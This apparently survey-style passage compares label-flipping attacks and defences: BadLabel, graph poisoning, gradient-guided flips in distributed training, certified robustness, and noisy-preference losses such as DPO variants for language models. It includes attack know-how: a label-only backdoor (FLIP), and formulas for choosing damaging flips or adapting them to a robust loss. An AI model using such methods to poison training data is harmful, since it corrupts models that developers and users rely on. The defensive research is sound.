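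Loss correction loses most of its advantage even without an attacker. On ordinary instance-dependent noise at 40%, T-Revision reached 78.5% and peer loss 81.1%, compared with 78.9% for cross-entropy. This is unsurprising, because both methods assume that flips within a class don't depend on the input. BadLabel does much more harm to the other methods. Cross-entropy scored 20 points lower under BadLabel than under instance-dependent noise, and DivideMix fell from 85.8% to 58.4%. Good results on instance-dependent noise are therefore weak evidence of resistance to deliberately chosen flips.

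Results on the other datasets were mostly similar. On MNIST with 40% BadLabel, cross-entropy reached 74.4%, T-Revision 69.3% and peer loss 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, T-Revision kept a five-point lead over cross-entropy (40.6% against 35.4%). BadLabel hardly affected RoG there. RoG, which fits a statistical model of each class to the network's features, scored 60.8% with symmetric noise and 58.6% with BadLabel, though it reached only 64.2% on CIFAR-10. The flips also worked against a different network design, a 40-layer DenseNet, which scored 57.5% on CIFAR-10 at the 40% rate when trained with cross-entropy, close to the ResNet's 58.8%.

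These figures overstate how well most of the methods would do in practice. Except for RoG, whose figure is an average over the last ten epochs, they are the highest test accuracy at any epoch, and a defender without clean test labels can't tell which epoch that is. With 40% symmetric noise, cross-entropy peaked at 79.9% but averaged 64.8% over the last ten epochs. With BadLabel, it peaked at 58.8% and ended at 55.7%. Stopping early therefore undoes much less of the damage from crafted flips than from symmetric noise.

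Under cross-entropy, BadLabel causes roughly one mistake per flip. The error rate was 23% with 20% of the labels flipped and 41% with 40% flipped, as if the network had learned the wrong label for each flipped cluster. The attack on the ten groups used only a little over half a flip per mistake, because it left almost half of the target group's labels correct. BadLabel may therefore not be the strongest attack for the number of labels it flips. Flipping just over half the labels in twice as many clusters might cause more mistakes, if the network predicts a single label for each cluster.

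### When most labels are wrong

The results at 60% and 80% need to be read separately because most labels are wrong at those rates. Under symmetric noise, the correct label is still the most common, but crafted flips can make a wrong label the most common across large parts of the data.

| Method | 60%, symmetric | 60%, BadLabel | 80%, symmetric | 80%, BadLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 69.8% | 39.6% | 43.0% | 17.8% |
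| T-Revision | 78.1% | 36.0% | 64.5% | 14.9% |
| Peer loss | 79.0% | 36.2% | 61.9% | 15.9% |
| DivideMix | 94.8% | 28.4% | 82.0% | 6.9% |

DivideMix scored 6.9%, below the 10% that guessing would give, because it learned the attacker's labels. These columns are weak evidence of how good the methods are, since if the attacker has relabeled most of the trucks as frogs, the labels alone give no reason to prefer "truck".

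### Networks fit the wrong labels first

Methods for noisy labels often rely on early learning, in which a network usually fits correct labels before wrong ones, so the wrong labels have higher losses for a while. When BadLabel flipped 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues found that the wrong labels tended to have lower losses than the correct ones after five epochs. By the tenth epoch, the two groups were nearly indistinguishable.

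This is plausible given which labels were flipped. A network easily learns a cluster of clear, similar images that share the same wrong label. Many of the remaining correct labels are on ambiguous images, which a network learns slowly however they are labeled.

A method that treats examples with low loss as correctly labeled then keeps the wrong labels and discards the correct ones. GCE's weighting would fail in the same way, as it did when all 60 flips were in one of the ten groups. Anchor-point estimates of the transition matrix are also less reliable, because a confidently fitted cluster of wrong labels looks like a set of anchor points for the wrong class. The estimate then shows few flips to correct, which may be why T-Revision did no better than cross-entropy.

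*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) includes a comparison that isolates the problem of judging labels with a network that has already learned them. The paper studies FLIP, a backdoor attack that changes only training labels. Flipping 3% of the CIFAR-10 labels made a network classify 99.7% of trucks carrying a faint added pattern as "deer", while its accuracy on normal images fell by only about three points.

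To detect the flips, Dey and Islam measured how many of each image's nearest neighbors had a different label, and varied only the features used to find the neighbors. They scored each set of features by the probability that a random flipped example ranks as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5. In a dog-to-cat version of the attack, features from the poisoned network scored 0.546, which made them almost useless for this check, while features from DINOv2, which was not trained on the labels, scored 0.967.

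### Robust DivideMix

Zhang and colleagues' own defence uses the reversal and builds on DivideMix, which trains two networks and sorts the examples by loss. DivideMix treats the low-loss examples as correctly labeled and the rest as unlabeled, and trains each network on the split made by the other.

Robust DivideMix trains both networks for a few epochs and then changes the labels before sorting the examples. Each label starts as a list with 1 for the given class and 0 for the rest. The method adds −λ · ln p_j to the entry for each class j, where p_j is the network's probability for that class and λ sets the size of the change. It then computes losses with one class per example. If that class is the one with the largest entry, a label changes when the network assigns the original class more than exp(1/λ) times the probability of the least likely class, which is 3.5 times at λ = 0.8.

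The method therefore changes labels that the network already fits well to a class with a very high loss, and leaves poorly fitted labels unchanged. Since the network fits the wrong labels first, they now have the higher losses, and the low-loss group is mostly correct. Training then continues on the original labels. The method updates the split only when a two-group statistical model fits the losses quickly, which suggests that the groups are separable.

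On CIFAR-10 with BadLabel, Robust DivideMix reached 92.1% accuracy at a 20% flip rate, 86.7% at 40%, 76.5% at 60% and 27.4% at 80%. Without the label change, its accuracy at the 40% rate was only 60.2%.

The method did less well on CIFAR-100, where it scored 46.6% at the 40% flip rate, compared with RoG's 58.6%. At 20%, six of the other methods did better. Zhang and colleagues' own tables contradict their claim that their method had the highest accuracy at every flip rate.

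Tuning Robust DivideMix also requires knowing a good deal about the attack. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2 for symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, and to 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 for BadLabel at 20%, 40% and 60%. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 70.3% at λ = 0.2, 86.7% at 0.8 and 73.8% at 1.0. A defender who doesn't know the flip rate could easily choose a poor value. On ordinary annotation errors, Robust DivideMix performed about as well as DivideMix, with accuracy of 92.7% against 92.6% on the worst human labels for CIFAR-10.

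### MAE and GCE are missing from the tests

The eleven methods in the BadLabel tests do not include MAE, GCE or symmetric cross-entropy, although Zhang and colleagues mention GCE in their review of earlier work. Searches found no later test of any of these losses on BadLabel, even in papers that reuse its flips, though one may exist.

The closest test comes from Oyen and colleagues, who noted in 2022 that several noise-handling methods, including symmetric cross-entropy, had not been evaluated on noise that depends on the input. They tested recent methods on such noise and found reduced accuracy. However, their flips follow fixed formulas and don't adapt to the method being tested.

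It is hard to predict how well GCE would do on BadLabel. The attack gives each example the label to which a well-trained network assigns the lowest probability, and GCE almost ignores such labels. But an untrained network gives all ten classes a probability of about 0.1, so GCE initially gives correct and wrong labels the same weight. If the network then learns the clusters first, GCE will give the wrong labels more weight than the correct ones.

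The results for T-Revision and peer loss are also inconclusive, because neither method down-weights implausible labels as GCE does. The results for Co-teaching and DivideMix are somewhat more relevant, because both use the network's own losses to identify which labels are likely to be correct. Both did better than cross-entropy when 20% of labels were flipped, but no better at 40%.

### Label poisoning on graphs

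Graph classifiers predict labels for the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbors, so a wrong label can affect predictions for many nodes around it. Usually only a few nodes have labels to train on, so each flip matters more.

*Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach, 2026) compares three methods for noisy labels on graphs (PIGNN, RTGNN and CRGNN) with CP, an existing defence against poisoning, and CoLAT, the paper's own defence. It uses two earlier attacks that choose flips to cause the most errors after training. Repeating the training for every possible set of flips would take too long, so both attacks approximate training with a simpler model. NTK is designed for two classes and SMulti for several. The table gives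 test accuracy on Cora ML, a citation graph.

| Method | Clean labels | NTK, 10% | NTK, 20% | SMulti, 10% | SMulti, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.7% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 66.7% | 49.3% |
| PIGNN | 82.4% | 67.3% | 51.6% | 74.5% | 69.1% |
| RTGNN | 63.0% | 58.9% | 47.8% | 57.4% | 51.5% |
| CRGNN | 80.9% | 63.1% | 54.3% | 62.1% | 49.3% |
| CP | 81.2% | 65.6% | 53.3% | 69.7% | 58.0% |
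| CoLAT | 83.8% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 78.8% | 74.7% |

Methods built for random noise sometimes helped against crafted flips on graphs. PIGNN, which adds a term to the loss based on relations between pairs of nodes, beat undefended training in 20 of the 24 poisoned settings across three graphs, but its benefit depended heavily on the attack. With 20% of the Cora ML labels flipped, it gained 20 points against SMulti and lost two against NTK. CRGNN did worse than no defence in most of the Cora ML settings.

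In each training round, CoLAT finds the nodes whose labels fit worst with their neighborhood, flips them to the labels that most increase the classifier's loss, and trains on the result. FLORAL, a defense for kernel machines, also trains against adversarial label flips.

In one run on Cora ML, SMulti flipped 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them, moved 7 to other wrong classes and flipped 13 correct labels. This raised the number of wrong labels from 28 to 31, but test accuracy improved by 12 points, evidently because the location of the wrong labels mattered more than their number.

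CoLAT relies on linked nodes tending to belong to the same class. On a graph of actors where linked nodes often belong to different classes, it did no better than undefended training against NTK and about four points better against SMulti at the 10% rate.

Bissessur and colleagues argue that robust losses fail to distinguish poisoned labels from examples that are naturally hard. Their main comparison includes neither MAE nor GCE, so it doesn't directly test this claim for the losses discussed here.

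### Flips chosen during training

BadLabel fixes its flips before the defender starts training. In distributed training, where many workers compute updates on their own data, a malicious worker could choose new flips in every round. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies an attacker who sees the current model and its gradients but can change only labels.

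The attacker tries to make the gradient from the poisoned batch point as far as possible from the honest one. For a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, this is easy to calculate. The honest gradient has one row of numbers for each class, g_1 to g_c. Changing the label of example x from y to j reduces the agreement between the two gradients in proportion to

g_j · x − g_y · x

In each round, the attacker finds the best wrong label for each example it controls, then flips the examples with the largest positive values until the round's budget runs out. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that no other choice reduces the agreement more in that round, though the rule may not be the best over the whole of training.

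On MNIST and CIFAR-10, these flips generally reduced accuracy more than the same number of random ones. The attack also worked on a two-layer network, for which the proof doesn't hold. For a given number of flips, it often did more harm when the attacker could choose from a larger share of the data, which gives a better chance of finding damaging flips.

The flip budget here limits each round separately. The attacker can flip different examples each round, so the share of examples mislabeled at some point can be much larger than the budget. This makes the attack stronger than a fixed set of flips of the same size.

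All the models were trained with cross-entropy, so the experiments don't measure what a robust loss would add. To limit extreme influence, the server combined the workers' updates by taking the median of each coordinate, or by removing the largest and smallest 10% of values before averaging, but the flips still did substantial damage. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi suggest that updates computed from real images and permitted labels look too ordinary for these rules to remove. A bounded loss faces a similar difficulty, because many flipped labels that push in the same direction can do damage even if no single label has an extreme effect.

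### Attackers who know the defence

None of the noise-handling methods above was tested against flips designed specifically to defeat it. BadLabel and the two graph attacks all target ordinary training. Such tests can show that a method fails, but success shows only that it withstood those particular flips. Anyone claiming that a defence withstands any placement of flips within a budget needs to test it against an attacker who tries to find the worst placement for that defence. Keeping the method secret isn't a dependable alternative, since many defences are published with their code.

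Robust DivideMix worked best against 40% BadLabel at λ = 0.8, but at that setting its average accuracy on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise was 74.5%, compared with 86.5% at λ = 0.2. An attacker who knows the defender has prepared for clusters can therefore gain by flipping labels at random.

Dey and Islam tested an attacker who had the defender's features and scoring code. One of their audits compares each image with the average image of every class, using features learned without labels, and deletes examples that fit another class better. This type of audit did best against the standard attack but was the first to miss the informed attacker's flips. That attacker could choose which examples to flip but not their new labels, so a more capable one might do more damage.

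Adapting an attack to GCE need not be difficult. In the linear case studied by El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, let m be the average of g_j · x over all classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. An example with label j then contributes

u_j^q · (m − g_j · x)

to the agreement between the gradients, where u_j is the probability of label j. Setting q = 0 gives the cross-entropy attack. The contributions of different examples still simply add up, so picking the best flips one by one remains optimal for the round.

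However, the attacker would choose different labels. Suppose the network assigns one wrong label a probability of 0.001 and another a probability of 0.2, and their values in the brackets are −3 and −1. The attacker prefers the first label against cross-entropy. Against GCE with q = 0.7, the contributions are −0.02 and −0.32, so the attacker prefers the second. An attacker who knows the loss therefore picks wrong labels to which the network already assigns a fairly high probability, because GCE down-weights them much less.

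An attack adapted to GCE has to measure the harm after training with the defender's loss, as the graph attacks do for ordinary training. Rerunning BadLabel with GCE in place of cross-entropy would be a weaker test. For any given network, both losses are highest on the class with the lowest predicted probability, so the algorithm would still favor the labels to which GCE gives the least weight.

It is sometimes unrealistic to assume that an attacker is well informed. A paid annotator, for example, may not know which loss the developer uses and probably can't see the gradients. Tests with fixed flips can help estimate the harm such an annotator could do, but they can't establish an upper limit on the harm from a better-informed attacker.

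## Defences that assume a budget of flips

A certificate gives an upper limit on the effect of label flips, which tests with fixed flips can't. For a given training set and new input, it provides a number r such that changing any r or fewer training labels would not change the prediction. This holds even if the attacker knows the loss, the features and the code.

The guarantee also applies if an attacker has already flipped at most r of the labels. The correct labels are then among the relabelings the certificate covers, so training on them would have given the same prediction. That prediction can still be wrong, because a model trained on correct labels also makes mistakes.

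In the ten-group example, predicting each group's majority label comes with such a certificate. If all 100 labels in a group are A, the prediction stays A after any 49 flips. Once an attacker has flipped 60 labels in group 1, the prediction there becomes B, and it is safe against only 9 more flips. A defender worried about 60 flips therefore has no guarantee for any of the ten predictions, although nine of them are correct.

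### Voting over random relabelings

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, obtained certificates by adding random flips on purpose. In effect, their method flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, repeats this for every possible outcome of the flips, and returns the majority prediction. Changing r of the original labels shifts the distribution of relabelings only slightly, so it can't overturn a lopsided vote. With two classes, if the winning class has a share p of the vote, the prediction is safe as long as

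r ≤ ln(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q))

At q = 30%, a 99% majority certifies 4 flips. Certifying 500 flips requires the losing class to have a vote share of about 10⁻¹⁴⁸, which is too small to establish by training a sample of classifiers and counting their votes.

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling and retraining by using a simple base model, regularized least squares on fixed features. With labels coded 0 and 1, the model's score for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and it predicts class 1 if the score is at least one half. The weights depend on the inputs but not on the labels, so under random flips the score is a sum of independent terms. The Chernoff bound then gives an upper limit on the probability that the score falls on the wrong side of one half.

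The table gives results for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart in MNIST, with 13,007 training images. The features came from a network trained on the other eight digits. Except in the first row, each figure is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and would still get right after any set of flips of that size.

| Classifier | 1 flip | 100 flips | 500 flips | 1,000 flips | 2,000 flips |
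|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, under attack | 99.0% | 91.6% | 46.7% | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Smoothed, q = 30% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 74.7% | 57.3% | 40.9% |
| Smoothed, q = 40% | 86.6% | 82.5% | 71.5% | 62.8% | 50.7% |
| Smoothed, q = 47.5% | 72.9% | 71.2% | 68.7% | 66.7% | 63.8% |

The first row shows accuracy under a simple attack, so a better attack could lower it further. At 500 flips, or 3.8% of the labels, smoothing guarantees accuracy at least 28 percentage points higher than the undefended network achieved. Smoothing is less impressive at 2,000 flips, because a classifier that always gives the same answer gets about 50% whatever the attacker does.

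These figures are for an attacker who can choose a different set of flips for every test image. An attacker who has to choose one set for all the test images would do less damage.

On harder data, only smaller budgets can be certified. On 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, with features learned without labels, certified accuracy was 62.3% at 100 flips and 12.0% at 400 flips (0.8% of the labels). On Dogfish, a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, the simple attack changed more than 99% of the undefended model's predictions using at most 23 flips per prediction. The smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of the test images against 23 flips.

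The certificates are conservative. In a group of 100 labels of A from the ten-group example, least squares with a negligible penalty gives each label a weight of 1/100. The method certifies 14 flips at q = 10%, although changing the majority takes 51. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a tighter bound that certifies about twice as many flips but can take a lot of computation. Without smoothing, this base model has an exact certificate, which can be found by sorting the training labels by how far flipping each would push the score towards the other class, then counting how many flips it takes to cross one half.

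The guarantee also holds only if the attacker can influence nothing except the labels in the final sum. Features learned from poisoned labels would break it. Strictly, the choice of penalty in these experiments would too, because the penalty depends on the training labels but the certificate treats it as fixed.

### Exact certificates for very wide networks

For a neural network, the weights on the training labels depend on the labels, so sorting no longer works. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, got around this with a result about very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, a network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer makes the same predictions as an SVM. The SVM's kernel is the neural tangent kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing how the network's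 outputs on them respond to small changes in its parameters.

An attacker's problem has two levels, because the effect of the chosen labels depends on the training that follows. SVM training is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues add these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, which leaves a single optimization. They then rewrite every product of variables as linear inequalities without approximation. The result is a mixed-integer linear program with three binary variables per labeled example, one for its label and two for whether its weight in the SVM is at the lower or upper limit.

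One optimization program minimizes the score of a single test input over all allowed labelings, which shows whether that prediction can change. A second program finds the labeling that changes the most test predictions. This collective certificate is usually closer to a real attack, because the developer trains once and the attacker must choose one set of flips for all test inputs.

The difference between them is large. On a two-class version of the citation graph Cora ML, with 20 labeled nodes, the individual certificates guaranteed no prediction of any graph network at a 20% budget. The collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would survive for all the networks shown. For a standard graph convolutional network, the guaranteed share was 86.4% at a 5% budget, 55.6% at 10% and 46.8% at 15%. (These shares count unchanged predictions, including wrong ones.)

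Beyond that point the curve often flattened. Between budgets of 20% and 25%, the guaranteed share stayed constant for the convolutional network and fell by only 0.8 points for two other designs, which had lost more than 25 points between 5% and 10%. The plateau appeared on several datasets and also for a network that does not use the graph. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain it. With 20 labels, raising the budget from 20% to 25% only increases the number of flips from four to five, so the plateau covers a very small range of attacks.

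That small number of labels reflects the method's main limit, which is that solving an integer program can take time that grows exponentially with the number of labels. The experiments could not go much beyond graphs the size of Cora ML and Citeseer with 10 or 20 labels per class. The certificate is also exact only at infinite width. The gap between a finite network and the SVM shrinks with high probability as the width grows, but a network that is too narrow may behave differently.

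### FLORAL trains on simulated flips

The integer program certifies any kernel SVM, but it doesn't make one more robust. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, try to do that with FLORAL, which trains a kernel SVM against a simulated attacker. An SVM's decision depends on a weight for each training example, which is zero for most examples and never exceeds a cap C. Each round of FLORAL has three steps:

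1. The simulated attacker lists the examples with the largest weights and flips the labels of a random half of them.
2. The SVM takes one gradient step on the flipped labels.
3. A projection restores the constraints that the weights have to satisfy.

Bal and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which the model moves first and the attacker responds. The attacker targets influential examples instead of maximizing the training loss, because the examples with the largest hinge loss after a flip are far from the boundary, and Bal and colleagues consider those easy to recognize as outliers. They prove that training converges to an equilibrium of the game if it starts close enough and takes small steps, but the proof doesn't bound the harm from real flips.

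If the data are already poisoned, the simulated attacker may flip a wrong label back. On Moon, a synthetic dataset of two crescents, FLORAL reversed 25–35% of the real flips this way.

The tests used 500 Moon points for training, the MNIST digits 1 and 7, and 20,000 IMDB film reviews represented by embeddings from the language model RoBERTa. The flipped labels were those of the Moon points farthest from a linear boundary and of IMDB reviews with large gradients. The MNIST flips came from the same kind of attack that FLORAL simulates. The table gives final accuracy on clean test labels.

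| Method | Moon, 25% flipped | MNIST 1/7, clean | MNIST 1/7, 10% | MNIST 1/7, 25% | IMDB, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORAL | 76.8% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| Plain SVM | 71.7% | 99.2% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 85.8% |
| LN-SVM | 69.3% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 71.2% | 85.2% |
| Curie | 69.7% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 82.2% | 85.9% |
| LS-SVM | 72.1% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 79.5% | 70.6% |
| K-LID | 69.0% | 98.7% | 94.5% | 71.2% | 85.9% |
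| Neural network | 64.7% | 99.3% | 93.0% | 73.8% | – |
| Network trained against input changes | 65.5% | 99.4% | 89.4% | 75.0% | – |
| RoBERTa | – | – | – | – | 77.2% |

Curie removes suspicious examples by clustering, LS-SVM relabels examples to match their neighbors, and K-LID reduces the weight of examples with unusual surroundings. Only LN-SVM corrects for noise as transition-matrix methods do, by replacing the products of labels in the SVM's objective with their expected values under independent flips at one common rate. Although it was given the true share of flipped labels, it did worse than the plain SVM on Moon and MNIST at 25% and on IMDB at 40%, but better on MNIST at 10%. T-Revision similarly failed to beat cross-entropy under 40% BadLabel. None of the baselines used MAE, GCE or another bounded loss.

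FLORAL's advantage depends on the data. On IMDB it beat RoBERTa by nine points, but a plain SVM on the embeddings got almost all of that gain. On MNIST with 25% of labels flipped, it beat the plain SVM by nine points and Curie by only about one. It usually stayed ahead against other published attacks at the same rate, though LS-SVM did slightly better against an attack by its own designers (90.6% to 90.3% on Moon).

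Bal and colleagues also ran randomized smoothing on the MNIST digits. With 10% of the labels flipped, smoothing reached 86.8% accuracy at its best setting, compared with 97.8% for FLORAL. Both figures measure accuracy under one attack, so they don't reflect the guarantee that smoothing provides and FLORAL lacks.

A defender still has to guess the size of the attack. A large simulated budget lowered FLORAL's accuracy on clean Moon labels and raised it on heavily poisoned ones. FLORAL's main Moon results use the best-performing budget. Robust DivideMix has the same problem with its λ.

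### Selecting examples by disagreement

A defender can also leave suspicious examples out of training. The simplest rule, dropping the examples with the highest loss, removes mislabelled examples but also the hard, informative ones near class boundaries. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (Horváth, Sintorn and Singh, 2026) tries to distinguish the two with three small networks, called proxies. Each trains briefly on the poisoned data and then ranks all examples by loss, from near 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. A mislabelled example should be hard for every proxy, while a boundary example should be hard for some and easy for others.

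They use two scores. DR-IS is the variance of an example's three ranks. TRV, the total rank variance, is m(1 − m), where m is the mean rank, so it is highest for examples of middling difficulty.

| Ranks from the three proxies | DR-IS | TRV |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 (typical wrong label) | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 (typical boundary example) | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.35 (wrong label that one proxy fits) | 0.08 | 0.19 |

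TRV is usually the better rule for discarding data because DR-IS would discard the boundary example before the mislabelled one in the last row.

The stated threat model lets the attacker change up to just under half the labels, choosing any examples and any new labels. The attacker may use a separate model trained on clean data, but must fix the flips before the defender draws the proxies. In the main targeted test, Horváth and colleagues used such a model to find the 25% of CIFAR-10 labels with the largest gradients, flipped them, and then trained on a selected quarter of the data.

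| Selection rule | Wrong labels in the selected quarter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2% | 74.7% |
| Largest prediction error (EL2N) | 86.6% | 9.4% |
| Largest average margin in training (AUM) | 0.1% | 79.7% |
| DR-IS | 7.2% | 81.9% |
| TRV | 3.6% | 85.9% |

AUM chose the cleanest data but kept mostly easy examples. With 40% of the labels flipped, TRV reached 80.3%, AUM 76.8% and random selection 65.3%.

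DR-IS works better as a guide for sampling from the full dataset. The sampler rarely draws low-scoring examples but weights them more heavily when it does, which leaves the average update unchanged. At the 25% flip rate, DR-IS reached 84.5% accuracy, compared with 74.9% for ordinary training, and the network memorized 15% of the wrong labels instead of 94%. DivideMix reached 84.8% but took 4.8 times as long.

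These results come with no certificate. The theorem that separates wrong labels from boundary examples needs at least 465 proxies even in the most favorable case, so it does not apply to three proxies. The method also assumes that wrong labels mostly have higher losses than correct ones, but BadLabel reverses this order early in training. Horváth and colleagues did not test BadLabel or an attacker who optimizes against the proxies, so their targeted flips are a fairly mild case.

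### Costs, and what a bounded loss could add

Robust losses require the least compute of these defences and are the easiest to apply to a large model. The clean-accuracy column lists accuracy with the defence first, then without it.

| Defence | What it relies on | Extra computing | Clean accuracy | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Features the attacker can't affect | Little; grows in proportion to the training set | 94.5% / 99.1%, MNIST 1/7 | Least squares on fixed features, up to 60,000 images |
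| Exact certificate | A very wide network | An integer program, exponential at worst | Unchanged | Graph networks with 10 or 20 labels per class |
| FLORAL | Real flips that resemble the simulated ones | 500 to 1,000 rounds with a kernel | 99.1% / 99.2%, MNIST 1/7 | Kernel SVM on embeddings of 20,000 reviews |
| DR-IS sampling | High losses on wrong labels | 2–4% of training | 92.5% / 93.7%, CIFAR-10 | 19-layer image network, 50,000 images |
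| Robust loss | Correct labels in the majority wherever the classifier treats inputs alike | Almost none | Depends on the loss; MAE may fail to train | Most neural networks |

Of these defences, only smoothing and the exact certificate guarantee individual predictions. The 2bB bound for bounded losses also holds whichever labels are flipped, but it limits only the average loss on the training examples, so an attacker could still concentrate all the damage on one person's loan application.

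A robust loss would fit well inside randomized smoothing, though Rosenfeld and colleagues tested only least squares. The bound on r applies to any learning algorithm, and the flips that smoothing adds are symmetric noise, which these losses are designed to tolerate. The vote is hard to compute for a neural network, because there is no simple formula for it. If a defender trains 1,000 networks on random relabelings and all of them agree on an input, the winning share of the vote is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence. That certifies 1 flip at q = 10% and 22 flips at q = 40%, so a useful certificate needs a network that stays accurate with nearly half of its labels flipped at random.

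Partition-based aggregation, an earlier approach mentioned by Sabanayagam and colleagues, works with any loss and takes less computation. The defender splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each, so a flip can change only one vote. If 40 of 50 models vote for A and 10 for B, 14 flips cannot change the winner. However, each model trains on only a fiftieth of the data.

The exact certificate is harder to adapt because it relies on SVM training being convex, and a bounded loss such as the ramp loss would make it non-convex. The conditions that describe the solution would then also allow classifiers that training would never choose, so the program could at best give a conservative answer. In FLORAL, the ramp loss would remove the influence of examples far on the wrong side of the boundary, but the simulated attacker would then stop selecting those examples and would no longer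 flip wrong labels among them back to the correct ones.

Selection is the easiest method to combine with a bounded loss, since it changes only which examples the network sees. Horváth and colleagues point this out but did not test the combination. In their test with 25% wrong labels, TRV reduced that share to 3.6%, which would lower the 2b limit for zero-one loss from 50% to 7.2% on the selected examples. An attacker who knew the selection rule would try to get more flips through it.

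## Flipped preferences in language model training

Developers train language models on comparisons between answers using losses closely related to cross-entropy, so most of what holds for classifiers also holds here. Most tests of the robust versions of these losses have used random flips or flips that follow a fixed rule, but a study from October 2026 tested several versions against deliberately placed flips.

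### Two answers and one label

A preference pair consists of a prompt, an answer that an annotator preferred and an answer that the annotator rejected. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard statistical model of such choices, gives each answer a hidden reward r and sets

P(the annotator prefers answer 1) = σ(r_1 − r_2), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

In the original form of RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high rewards while keeping it close to a starting version, the reference model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines these two steps. It computes a margin for each pair from the probabilities that the trained model π and the reference model π_ref give the two answers:

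z = β · [ln(π(preferred)/π_ref(preferred)) − ln(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected))]

In DPO, a small β lets the model move further from the reference model. The loss is L(z) = −ln σ(z), where σ(z) is the model's probability u for the given label, so DPO is two-class cross-entropy. A flip swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which changes z to −z and u to 1 − u.

Most of the theory covers log-linear policies ("policy" is the field's word for a model that chooses answers). Each answer has a fixed list of features ψ, and its probability is proportional to exp(θ·ψ), so training adjusts only the weights θ. Write v for the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. If the reference model has the same form, then

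z = β · (θ − θ_ref)·v

DPO is then logistic regression on the difference vectors v, with a boundary through the origin. Long and Servedio's three points could be the difference vectors of a preference dataset, and DPO would fail on them in the same way.

### Four losses for noisy preferences

| Method | Loss on a pair | Noise it assumes | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | (1 − ε)·L(z) + ε·L(−z) | Symmetric | Trainer sets ε |
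| rDPO | [(1 − ε)·L(z) − ε·L(−z)] / (1 − 2ε) | Symmetric | Trainer must know ε |
| SymPO | 1/(1 + exp(z)), or another symmetric loss | Class-conditional, rates below one half | Not needed |
| FA-DPO | −ln[(1 − ε_x)·u + ε_x·(1 − u)] | Instance-dependent | Learned for each pair |

cDPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, smooths the labels: it treats each one as correct with probability 1 − ε. rDPO, from Chowdhury and colleagues in 2024, is the backward correction of Natarajan and colleagues applied to pairs. Because L(−z) = L(z) + z, both losses are DPO plus a multiple of the margin:

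cDPO = L(z) + ε·z

rDPO = L(z) − [ε/(1 − 2ε)]·z

cDPO therefore discourages large margins, while rDPO rewards them without limit.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced SymPO in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. SymPO replaces cross-entropy with a loss that meets the symmetry condition. The sigmoid version of this loss equals 1 − u, or half of MAE. They proved that minimizing such a loss on noisy pairs ranks all answers correctly if there is unlimited data. A correct ranking is enough for the trained model to earn a higher average reward than the reference model.

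Nishimori and colleagues used the arbitrary order of the answers in a pair to reduce class-conditional noise to symmetric noise. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and annotators mislabel half of the other 20% and none of the 80%, the equivalent symmetric rate is 10%. The reduction requires pairs in which the first answer is better to resemble those in which the second is better. If the first answer always comes from one model and the annotator favors that model, the flips fall only on pairs in which the other answer is better, so the noise depends on the pair.

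In their tests, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained on 20,000 pairs with random flips, and another language model judged its answers against reference answers. On the UltraFeedback dataset with 40% of pairs flipped, the win rate was 60.7% for the sigmoid loss, 55.5% for DPO, 55.2% for rDPO with the true flip rate and 54.4% for cDPO. Part of the sigmoid loss's lead over DPO is unrelated to noise, since it was already three points ahead with no added flips.

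FA-DPO is a forward correction with a separate flip rate for each pair. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate this rate, ε_x, with a logistic model from features such as the answers' lengths and the language model's uncertainty. Training alternates between this noise model and the language model. If ε_x exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and FA-DPO in effect relabels the pair.

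To test FA-DPO, Xu and colleagues flipped every pair that scored above a threshold under a randomly initialized logistic model of similar features. With 40% of UltraFeedback pairs flipped, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with FA-DPO identified the better answer in 78.9% of clean test pairs, compared with 65.7% for cDPO, 65.0% for DPO and 64.0% for rDPO.

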